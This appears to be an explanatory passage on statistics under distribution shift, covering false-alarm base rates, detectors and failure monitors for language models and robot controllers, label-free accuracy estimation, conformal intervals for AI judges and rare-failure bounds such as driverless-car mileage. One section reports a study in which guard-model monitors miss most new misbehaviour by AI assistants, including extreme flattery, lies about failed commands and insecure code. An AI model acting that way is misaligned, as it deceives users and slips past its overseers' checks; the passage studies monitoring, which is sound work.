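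| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Suppose one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar cases and 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 cases it raises 5,090 alarms, of which only 95, or about 2%, are correct. If one case in ten were unfamiliar, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. To make half of the alarms correct at the rate of one in 1,000, engineers would have to cut false alarms from 5% of familiar cases to about 0.1%. After a long series of false alarms, the people who check them are also more likely to miss a real one, since people overlook more targets when targets are rare.

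Requiring two alarms in a row would raise the share of correct alarms to 27% if the detector's errors were independent. But the detector tends to make the same error on two pictures taken a moment apart, so the real gain would be smaller.

When unfamiliar cases are rare, a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms. This is because AUROC measures how often the detector gives an unfamiliar case a higher score than a familiar one, which doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar cases are.

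### Detectors for language models

Perplexity is a common measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, which are words or parts of words, it is

exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)]

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Higher values mean that the text was harder to predict.

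No score is reliable for every kind of text. *AP-OOD* (2026) compared scores on a small language model. Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance detected Twitter posts almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.98, but their AUROCs on posts from the forum 4chan were only 0.65 and 0.35. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the unfamiliar text as more familiar than text like the training data.

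In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores help catch new kinds of misbehaviour by AI assistants. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, including extreme flattery and lies about failed software commands. Then they added detectors of unfamiliar text and set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. They also tested the detectors on harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

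| Method | Unsafe conversations caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five guard models | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The ensemble didn't help because its members gave very similar scores. Perplexity helped most when unusual wording ran through the whole reply, as in flattery. It helped less when a lie took up only a few words, because averaging over the text weakened the signal. Mahalanobis distance caught slightly more on average, but flagged almost any Swahili text until the researchers added the examples. No method caught more than 2% of the conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code. These detectors are useful additions to a guard model, but they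 miss most unfamiliar misbehaviour.

### Warnings before a robot fails

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) control robots from camera images and written instructions. *VLA-Scope* (2026) points out that a VLA may succeed under a shift, and that two runs under the same kind of shift can end differently. Detecting unfamiliar scenes therefore isn't enough, so researchers try to predict whether the current run will fail.

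Many monitors read the VLA's internal activity, which can reveal a problem before it is visible in the scene. Engineers must refit these monitors for each VLA, whereas monitors that only watch the robot can work with many VLAs, according to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Some methods need no examples of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether the robot's successive plans agree where they overlap, and *Progress Probes* (2026) compares the robot's estimated progress with that of successful demonstrations.

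*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a widely used open-source vision-language-action model, on five simulated household tasks. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. Mahato and Ren then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed runs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972. Disagreement between the actions OpenVLA chose for slightly altered images had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

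The probe is less useful than one would expect from its AUROC of 0.972. Few steps come just before a failure, so many of its alarms are false. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold varies, was only 0.352. With an unaltered image, the probe gave an average of 3.3 warnings per run, though some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails even with a clear view. When the researchers displaced the image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. The training and test runs also began from the same positions, so the probe may partly have recognised runs it had already seen.

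Disagreement worked better in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Disagreement among variants of one VLA detected failures with an average AUROC of 0.866 across 12 sets of shifted tasks, compared with 0.814 for repeatedly sampling actions from a single VLA. Mahato and Ren's result may have been worse because their task, finding the last steps before a failure, is probably harder than telling failed runs from successful ones.

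A warning also has to come early enough to act on. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) restarted OpenVLA from saved moments in failed simulated runs to find the point of no return, after which the model's estimated chance of success stayed at 10% or less. Their monitor estimated the probability of failure throughout each run and raised an alarm when that probability exceeded a chosen threshold.

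| Threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

A strict threshold avoids most false alarms but catches only a third of the failures while they can still be avoided. Waiting for more evidence makes the prediction more accurate but leaves less time to act on it.

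*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu et al., 2026) estimates a robot's chance of success from how closely its run resembles successful demonstrations. Each moment in the demonstrations is given a random string of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the string from the VLA's internal activity and the time elapsed. Time is included because an open gripper is normal before the robot picks something up but may be a bad sign afterwards. If n similar moments have different strings, the network's best prediction is the average of those strings, and the mean square of its entries is about 1/n. The outputs are therefore near zero for common situations and larger for rare ones. A formula with two adjustable numbers, fitted to runs with known outcomes, converts the size of these outputs into a probability of success.

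With the VLA π0.5, this method had an AUROC of 0.876 for failures, compared with 0.731 for a linear classifier trained directly on successful and failed runs. Its average calibration error was 0.062. Predicting the average success rate for every run gave a lower calibration error, 0.017, but an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, so good calibration alone doesn't make a warning useful.

Huang and colleagues also report good results under shift, but they used runs with known outcomes to refit the formula for each set of changed conditions. A robot on its first day in a new kitchen has no such runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that engineers generally calibrate failure detectors in the original conditions, and the detectors' error rates may not stay the same in new ones. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports a new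 monitor whose limits on missed failures and false alarms held in up to 86% of experimental runs with unseen tasks, compared with at most 21% for earlier monitors.

### What a system can do after an alarm

The simplest response to an unfamiliar case is to abstain. The checker can record "unknown" instead of "arrived", an AI assistant can withhold a reply, and a company can switch to a simpler model. Abstaining is harder for a robot holding a pan over a stove, because stopping can be dangerous too. Mahato and Ren suggest that a separate supervisor could hand control to a stopping procedure engineers have already tested.

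A system can also gather more observations. The delivery robot could take a second picture with a flash or from the other side of the step. This helps if the first picture was dark or something blocked the view, but a second picture of a parcel locker would be as unfamiliar as the first. The system must also detect that it needs another view. Liang and colleagues tested 27 models that judge robots' work from video, and none signalled when the decisive view was missing. Engineers may therefore need to write a separate rule, such as taking a second picture whenever the distance score is high.

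Asking a person makes sense when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of asking:

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

Here p is the probability that the system is right. If a wrong verdict costs 40 euros and a doorstep visit costs 4, the company should send someone whenever p is below 90%. The rule depends on p being well calibrated, and calibration is least certain on unfamiliar cases.

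Huang and colleagues tested a version of this on 300 simulated runs. When an expert controller briefly helped the 10% of runs selected using their confidence score, the success rate rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, or 18 fewer failures for 30 interventions. Helping a random 9% of the runs raised it to only 89.7%. However, the researchers chose which runs to help based on each run's complete scores, which a working robot wouldn't have until the run was over. Intervening in 30% of the runs gave a lower success rate, 92.0%, than intervening in 10%.

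Reviewers' time also limits how many alarms a system can raise. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the 5,090 alarms in the earlier example would take about 170 hours and uncover 95 unfamiliar cases. Some of the reviewed cases can be used to reduce later false alarms, as the 20 Swahili examples were for Feng and colleagues. But reviewers should first confirm that the model handles such cases correctly, because once the detector treats them as familiar, it will stop flagging similar ones even if the model gets them wrong.

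## How can accuracy be estimated after a shift when labels are scarce?

An alarm shows that cases have changed, but not how often the system now gets them wrong. The direct way to find out is to label a random sample of the new cases, but labels can be slow or expensive to get. As Leest and colleagues point out, a lender may not know for months whether a borrower will default. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate accuracy from old labels and new unlabelled cases, or from a small number of new labels.

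### Reweighting the old test

Under covariate shift, the system's chance of being right on a given case x, written c(x), stays the same while the mix of cases changes:

accuracy in use = Σ p_use(x) c(x) = Σ p_ref(x) × [p_use(x) / p_ref(x)] × c(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the reference distribution, where labels exist. Importance weighting estimates it by giving each labelled test case the weight w(x) = p_use(x) / p_ref(x):

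estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the system got case i right and 0 if it didn't.

In the test with 980 familiar and 20 rare cases, the system got 970 familiar and 10 rare cases right. If rare cases become 20% of use, each familiar case gets a weight of 0.80 / 0.98, or 0.816, and each rare case a weight of 0.20 / 0.02, or 10. The estimated accuracy is then (0.816 × 970 + 10 × 10) / 1,000, or 89.2%.

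The estimate now depends heavily on 20 cases. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (980 × 0.816² + 20 × 10²) ≈ 377

Even 377 is too high for this test, because the formula assumes that results vary equally in both groups, while the system is right 99% of the time on familiar cases and 50% on rare ones. The actual 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points, the same as from labelling about 190 random cases from the new mix.

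Engineers seldom know the new mix exactly, but they can estimate the weights with a classifier that tells old pictures from new ones, like the one used to detect shift. If they train it on equal numbers of each, a picture with probability p of being new gets a weight of p / (1 − p). A probability of 91% gives a weight of about 10, and 95% gives 19, so a small error in p changes the weight most for pictures that already have large weights.

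No weight helps when a kind of case is missing from the reference data. Suppose that half of the new 20% are parcel lockers, which the old test didn't include. If a is the system's accuracy on lockers, its overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.10 × a

which can be anything from 84.2% to 94.2%. Many programs rescale the weights so that they average 1, and such a program would report 93.6%, which is the accuracy on everything except lockers. Before rescaling, the correct weights average only 0.9, a sign that the old test doesn't cover a tenth of the new cases.

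### Why label-free estimates need assumptions

Consider again the checker that accepts 90% of the parcels that arrived and 30% of those that didn't. In summer, when 90% of parcels arrive, it accepts 84% of pictures and is right about 88%. To keep the example simple, suppose there are only two kinds of picture: those that seem to show a box, which it accepts, and those that don't. In December the share that seem to show a box falls to 66%. At least two explanations fit:

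| | More deliveries fail on ice | Darkness hides more parcels |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | How often arrivals and failures seem to show a box (label shift) | The chance of arrival for each kind of picture (covariate shift) |
| Parcels that arrived | 60% | 83% |
| Checker's accuracy | 82% | 79% |

The pictures are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only the pictures and the summer labels must give the same estimate in both, and that estimate will be wrong in at least one.

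The error can be much larger. If a new rule reversed the correct verdict for every picture without changing the pictures, the checker's accuracy would fall from 88% to 12%. An estimate based only on the pictures would be the same with or without the rule, so it must be off by at least 38 percentage points in one of the two cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a method can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the method's assumptions and the data together determine p(y|x) after the shift. Anyone who knew p(y|x) could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original task.

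Accuracy can also be estimated under assumptions less strict than pure covariate or label shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) allows the labels and a few features to change together, as long as the other features keep the same relation to them. For example, more customers might leave a company in some states and fewer in others, while leavers within each state look the same as before. Unlabelled data can then reveal the change if the other features distinguish the possible changes well enough. On real shifts, this method reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard methods.

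### Estimates from confidence and agreement

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues propose, assumes that one confidence threshold remains informative after the shift:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled reference cases that it wasn't trained on.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of those cases above it equals the accuracy.
3. Run the model on unlabelled new cases. The share above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy.

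If the checker is right on 95% of 2,000 reference pictures, the threshold is set so that 100 of them score below it, say at 0.62. If 340 of 2,000 December pictures score below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 83%. The estimate is correct as long as the number of low-scoring pictures equals the number of errors, even if they aren't the same pictures. But if headlights make the checker very confident in wrong verdicts, the estimate will be too high.

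Other methods compare several models. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), if two copies of a model are trained on the same data from different random starting points, the rate at which they agree on familiar cases is about equal to their accuracy. The simplest method assumes that this still holds on new cases and uses the agreement rate there as the accuracy estimate.

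*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) makes a weaker assumption. Drawing the line that Miller and colleagues found between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy requires new labels. The paper found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same line, which engineers can draw without labels. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of old pictures and 80% of new ones, and another pair on 95% and 86%. The line through these points predicts that a model with 92.5% accuracy on old pictures will have 83% on new ones. (In practice, researchers first transform the percentages and use many pairs.)

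Engineers can check without labels whether the pairs lie on a line, and the method shouldn't be used if they don't. Even if they do, accuracy may follow a different line, for instance because the models share mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) notes that accuracy doesn't follow a line at all on some data, such as the question set SearchQA.

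### How accurate label-free estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared all of these methods except agreement-on-the-line on many shifts. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shift | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Agreement of two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
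| Small images (CIFAR-10), artificial distortions | 10.2 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| New kinds of object within known categories (Entity-13) | 22.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| New kinds of object within known categories (Nonliving-26) | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate in all five rows, but its error grew from under 1 point to 18. The error was largest on objects that weren't in the training data, where engineers most need an estimate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to importance weighting, because the researchers used a crude version that weighted cases only by the model's confidence.

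A recent comparison again favours ATC. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence-based methods on 197 shifts. Most were artificial distortions of small images, but some were skin photographs from seven other collections. ATC's average error was 4.4 points. The average error was 7.3 points for temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence until its average matches the accuracy on reference data, and 10.4 points for subtracting the fall in average confidence from the old accuracy.

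Li and colleagues trained their models on data in which some classes were rare. Such models tend to be overconfident when predicting common classes and underconfident when predicting rare ones, so one threshold doesn't suit both. Setting a separate threshold for each class reduced ATC's error to 3.5 points, and combining this with temperature scaling reduced it to 2.9. But when the new data contained only the two rarest classes, the average error across methods was 27.0 points with one setting for all classes and 21.7 with separate settings. Estimates of sensitivity were off by 15 points even with separate settings. A hospital therefore can't rely on a good estimate of overall accuracy to learn how many cancers its system misses.

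*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of estimating accuracy to relying only on the model under test, whose outputs become biased under shift. Its method adds a second, more general model as a guide. This should help when the two models make different mistakes.

Deciding where to send human labellers may only require ranking the new domains by accuracy, which is easier than estimating the accuracy in each. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used large language models to predict other models' mistakes in 15 domains. The rankings were more reliable when the domains differed widely in accuracy and when the predicted mistakes matched the real ones, which can only be confirmed with labels.

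### What a few new labels add

Engineers can estimate accuracy by labeling a random sample of new cases, which requires no assumption about the shift. They can reduce the margin of error by sampling suspicious cases more heavily. Suppose a model checks pictures, and a detector flags 10% of December's pictures as suspicious. The model is wrong on 40% of the flagged pictures and 1% of the others, so its overall error rate is 4.9%. With labels for 200 random pictures, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points. With labels for 100 flagged pictures and 100 others, it is about 2 points. Random sampling would need about 450 labels to match that.

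This is a stratified audit. The 200 audited pictures contain about 41 errors, or 20.5%, so the auditor has to weight each group by its true share:

0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 1% = 4.9%

This is importance weighting with exact weights, because the auditor chose the sampling rates. One error in 100 unflagged pictures is compatible with a true error rate as high as 5.4%, so an auditor worried about missed errors should label more unflagged pictures.

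Automatic verdicts can also make a small human sample more precise. The error-rate correction that Lee and colleagues use can fail when an AI judge's error rates change. A different estimator starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to correct for an unrepresentative draw:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose people accept 54% of 200 randomly chosen answers. The judge accepts 73% of the same 200 but only 70% of all 10,000, which suggests that the sampled answers are slightly better than average. Subtracting λ times this 3-point difference, with λ = 0.48, lowers the estimate to 52.6%. The best λ is the covariance between human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts, so it is near zero when the judge's verdicts are almost unrelated to people's. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered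 inference.

When a model is right half the time and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5, the margin of error with 200 labels is about 6 points, compared with 7 for human labels alone and 14 for the error-rate correction. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the margin is about 4 points, compared with 5 for the correction. The judge's error rates can differ from earlier measurements, but the 200 labeled answers must be a random sample of the new answers.

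The answers that people rate are often not a random sample, for example when volunteers choose what to rate. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, 2026) combines human ratings from a biased sample with imperfect ratings from AI "personas". A doubly robust estimator predicts a rating for every answer, then adds the average prediction error on the human-rated answers, weighted to correct for the sample's bias. Accurate predictions leave little error to add, whatever the weights, and correct weights make the added term cancel the predictions' errors on average. The estimate fails when both are poor.

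### Intervals for individual scores

Conformal prediction gives an interval for each case, whereas the methods so far estimate an average. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies it to AI judges' scores. Suppose people and a judge have both scored the same 99 essays. The analyst sorts the 99 differences between the judge's and the human scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, say 1.2 points. If the judge gives a new essay 7, the interval is 5.8 to 8.2.

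The new essay's difference is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This holds even if the judge is inaccurate, although a poor judge produces wider intervals. The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the new essay could just as well have been any of the 99, and an essay from a harder exam doesn't meet that condition.

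*SCOPE* (2026) lets a judge give a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, which is set using labelled cases to keep the error rate at or below 10%. The error rate stayed within that limit when the labelled and new cases came from the same benchmark, but it reached 20% when the threshold was set on an easier benchmark.

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. In one experiment in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a standard method's sets of possible answers included the right one 90.0% of the time overall but only 44.3% of the time in the worst-covered group. A version that used an audit raised that group's coverage to 85.9%, but the group's sets grew from an average of 3.4 answers to 8.2.

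Importance weights can in principle restore the guarantee under covariate shift. The analyst weights the old differences by how common similar cases are now, then finds the weighted 90th percentile. With text, however, a classifier can often tell old responses from new ones by style alone, which produces extreme weights and a very small effective sample.

*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tries to avoid this with a method called RoWCI. It reduces each response to a short description of features that explain the judge's errors, and calculates the weights from those descriptions instead of the full text. Two responses that differ only in style can then count as the same. The paper reports that RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target than that of other methods when the model, its way of responding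 or the topic changed.

RoWCI replaces one assumption with another, which is that responses with the same description have about the same distribution of true scores before and after the shift. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026), which uses RoWCI while training a language model, states this assumption. Every description that occurs among the new responses must also occur among the old ones. If a new model makes a kind of mistake that the description leaves out, the intervals can be too narrow, and nothing in the unlabelled data will show it.

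In *CS-WCP*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) show that more cautious methods can miss their targets less often but give less informative answers. They predicted whether AI judges' verdicts were correct, allowing the answer to be "correct", "incorrect" or both, and tested 336 shifts from one task to another. The ordinary conformal method fell below its 90% target in 128 of them. Their method, which allows for uncertainty about the new mix of cases, fell below the target in 48, but at least 87% of the time it answered "both", an answer that gives the user no information. Making an existing weighted method stricter gave 38 failures and slightly more "both" answers. Tuning that method with 60 labels from the new task left only 11 failures, but it answered "both" even more often.

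They also prove that no method can do much better without an assumption. If either answer could be right for any case, a method that guarantees 90% coverage must include each answer at least 90% of the time. On average, its sets then contain at least 1.8 of the two answers.

### Population changes and data faults

The covariate shift assumption can also fail because the data are wrong. Leest and colleagues tested this on the music service's prediction model. They measured performance by F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who do leave with the share of leavers the model finds. When they increased the share of less active subscribers, importance weighting estimated the F1-score to within 0.01 on average. When they simulated a failed database join that set half of the activity records to zero, its error was 0.16 because it weighted active subscribers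 with missing records as if they were inactive. Assuming that nothing had changed would have given an error of 0.09.

Optimal transport relies on the opposite assumption, that only the way the data are recorded has changed. It matches each new record to a labelled old one and reuses that label. Its error was 0.05 for the failed join but 0.41 for the change in behaviour.

Leest and colleagues propose using the pipeline's own records, such as a flag for each failed join, to distinguish pipeline faults from real changes in the data. Their method reproduces the fault in old labelled data, then weights those data using only features that the fault didn't affect. In subscriber data with both real changes over time and simulated missing values, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for optimal transport, and 13.5 for assuming no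 change.

The method can also show which fault is worth repairing. In one week of a simulated 12-week case, a failed join affected many subscribers but hardly reduced performance, while an error in the payment data reduced it much more. However, the main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified every fault. In another week of the simulation, the method missed a sharp fall in performance when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

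### Assumptions and signs of failure

| Method | What must hold | How failure can show |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | p(y\|x) is unchanged, and the old data include every kind of new case | The weights average well below 1, or a few cases carry most of the weight; a change in p(y\|x) shows only in new labels |
| ATC | The share of cases below the threshold still equals the error rate | New labels reveal many errors above the threshold |
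| Agreement-on-the-line | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement | Pairs of models scatter away from the line; shared mistakes show only in new labels |
| Stratified audit | The labels are right, and every group has a known chance of selection | Labellers disagree, or errors appear in the group that seemed safe |
| Prediction-powered inference | The human-labelled cases are a random sample of the new ones | The judge's acceptance rate in the sample differs from its overall rate by more than chance would explain |
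| Conformal intervals | Old and new cases are exchangeable, or the weights make them so | Too many new human scores fall outside the intervals |
| Reproducing data faults | Engineers have found the important faults, and the unaffected features capture the change in population | Estimates disagree with labels that arrive later |

A small set of new labels can therefore test an existing estimate even when the set is too small to replace it. Suppose a judge's error rate is expected to be at most 10%, and people check 60 of its verdicts on new cases. If the true rate is 10%, they will find 11 or more errors only about 3% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 20%, as in the worst case for *SCOPE*, they will find that many about two-thirds of the time.

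## How can the rate of a very rare failure be estimated?

Sixty new labels may be enough to show that an error rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, but they are almost useless for estimating the rate of a failure that happens once in a million uses. A test of ordinary size will probably contain no such failure, and engineers then have to work out how much they can conclude about the failure rate from seeing none.

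### The rule of three

Suppose that a delivery robot fails with probability p on each trip, independently of its other trips. The chance of no failures in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n trips without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 such trips the bound is 0.3%, so the record is still consistent with 3,000 failures per million trips. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The bound means only that a robot with a failure rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 trips without a failure. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes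 3 million trips without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the test has to be 58% longer to support the same claim.

The rule also assumes that trips are independent and that the evaluator notices every failure. If the robot made its 1,000 trips to only ten doorsteps, and success depends entirely on the doorstep, the engineers have only ten independent trials, and the upper bound rises to 26% of doorsteps. An evaluator that misses 30% of failures raises the original bound from 0.3% to 0.43%, because each failure has a 70% chance of being recorded.

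### How many miles it takes

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of doing so without a death.

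Other claims need even more driving. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, enough to expect 96 deaths. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, driving about 5 billion miles gives only a 50% chance of showing that the fleet is safer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to estimate injury rates.

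*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This has little effect on the 5-billion-mile figure, because the fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance, but the error is large for a much safer fleet. If the death rate were 90% below the human one, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give a requirement of only 31 million miles. By the rule of three, even a fleet with no deaths would need at least 275 million miles to show that its death rate is below the human one.

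Another objection is that developers already know something about a car before they put it on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much their confidence should increase with driving. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and think the two rates are equal if it isn't. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 96% sure. That is much less driving than 275 million miles, but the conclusion depends on whether the original 90% was justified.

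### Waymo's record

The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. By its count, they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In Waymo's newer figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, the reduction is 95%, or 55 crashes.

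These numbers imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 extends up to about 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be an 85% reduction. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The data come from Waymo, though it bases its crash counts on reports that federal rules require. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over about 50 million driverless miles. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and they kept only 22% of the 736 they examined across all companies. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin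 the cars had 4% more crashes than people, but according to Collision Repair Mag the study covered only about 555,000 miles there, and people crashing at the average rate would have about two crashes over that distance.

The study still relied on the company's own mileage figures. Federal rules don't require operators to report miles, and IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies because they didn't publish their mileage.

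Waymo includes fatal crashes in its "serious injury or worse" category but doesn't report them separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate from 2013, 271 million miles would involve about three deaths. A fleet that drove that far without a death would still be slightly short of the 275 million miles it needs. The true benchmark for these cities and streets may differ from the national rate.

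The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher, as saying that it will take a billion miles to know about fatalities. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance. A fleet would have to cause five or fewer to show that its rate was lower, so a fleet with half the human death rate would have roughly an even chance of showing this.

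Critics have also asked whether the injury figures look better because the cars are often empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, and an empty car has no occupants who could be injured. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reply for injuries in general, but a weaker one for the 95% reduction in serious injuries, to which empty seats may have contributed a little.

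### Which roads and which software

*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Thomas, 2016) points out that test miles support a general claim about safety only if the cars meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often. The company's comparison covers surface streets in five areas and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little. The analysts adjust the human crash rate for the parts of each city where the cars drive most, but they lack the data to adjust for time of day.

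Waymo noted in an earlier version of its safety page that the cities where it operated had no appreciable snowfall, so neither its cars' record nor the human benchmark includes snow. That makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves the crash rate in a snowy city unknown. Koopman makes a similar criticism in The New Republic. The article also reports that Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio after a car was swept onto a flooded road.

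The software also changes, while the rule of three assumes that p stays the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that separating them by release would weaken the statistics, that studies of earlier safety systems often pool data even from different manufacturers, and that recent miles make up a larger share of the total because the fleet has grown. More than a third of the 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026.

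Pooling shows whether the service as a whole has reduced serious crashes, but it could hide a bad update. Suppose a new release made serious crashes ten times as common. In its first 10 million miles, about two and a half weeks of driving at the fleet's recent pace, it would cause about one serious crash. The pooled reduction would fall only from 95% to 93%, while the cars then on the road would have only about 48% fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. The company therefore relies on a separate safety review before each release.

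Some evidence on fatal crashes comes from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations concentrate on dangerous situations, so they test the software far more efficiently than ordinary driving does. But they don't give a death rate, and they leave out any crash that only a driverless car would cause.

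### Sampling hard cases more often

Importance sampling turns tests on hard cases into an estimate of the overall rate. The weights work as they do when engineers re-estimate average accuracy after a shift, except that here the engineers choose the sampling distribution themselves. If p(x) is how often situation x occurs in use and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, then

failure rate = average over the test of [p(x) / q(x)] × failure(x)

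where failure(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one delivery in 1,000 involves black ice on the steps and the robot falls on 2% of those, or 20 falls per million deliveries. Falls on dry steps are much rarer. In 10,000 ordinary simulated trips, engineers would probably see no falls. Instead, they put ice in half the trips and see 100 falls in those 5,000. Each fall gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again 20 per million. The 95% margin of error is about 20% of that figure. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million trips to match that precision.

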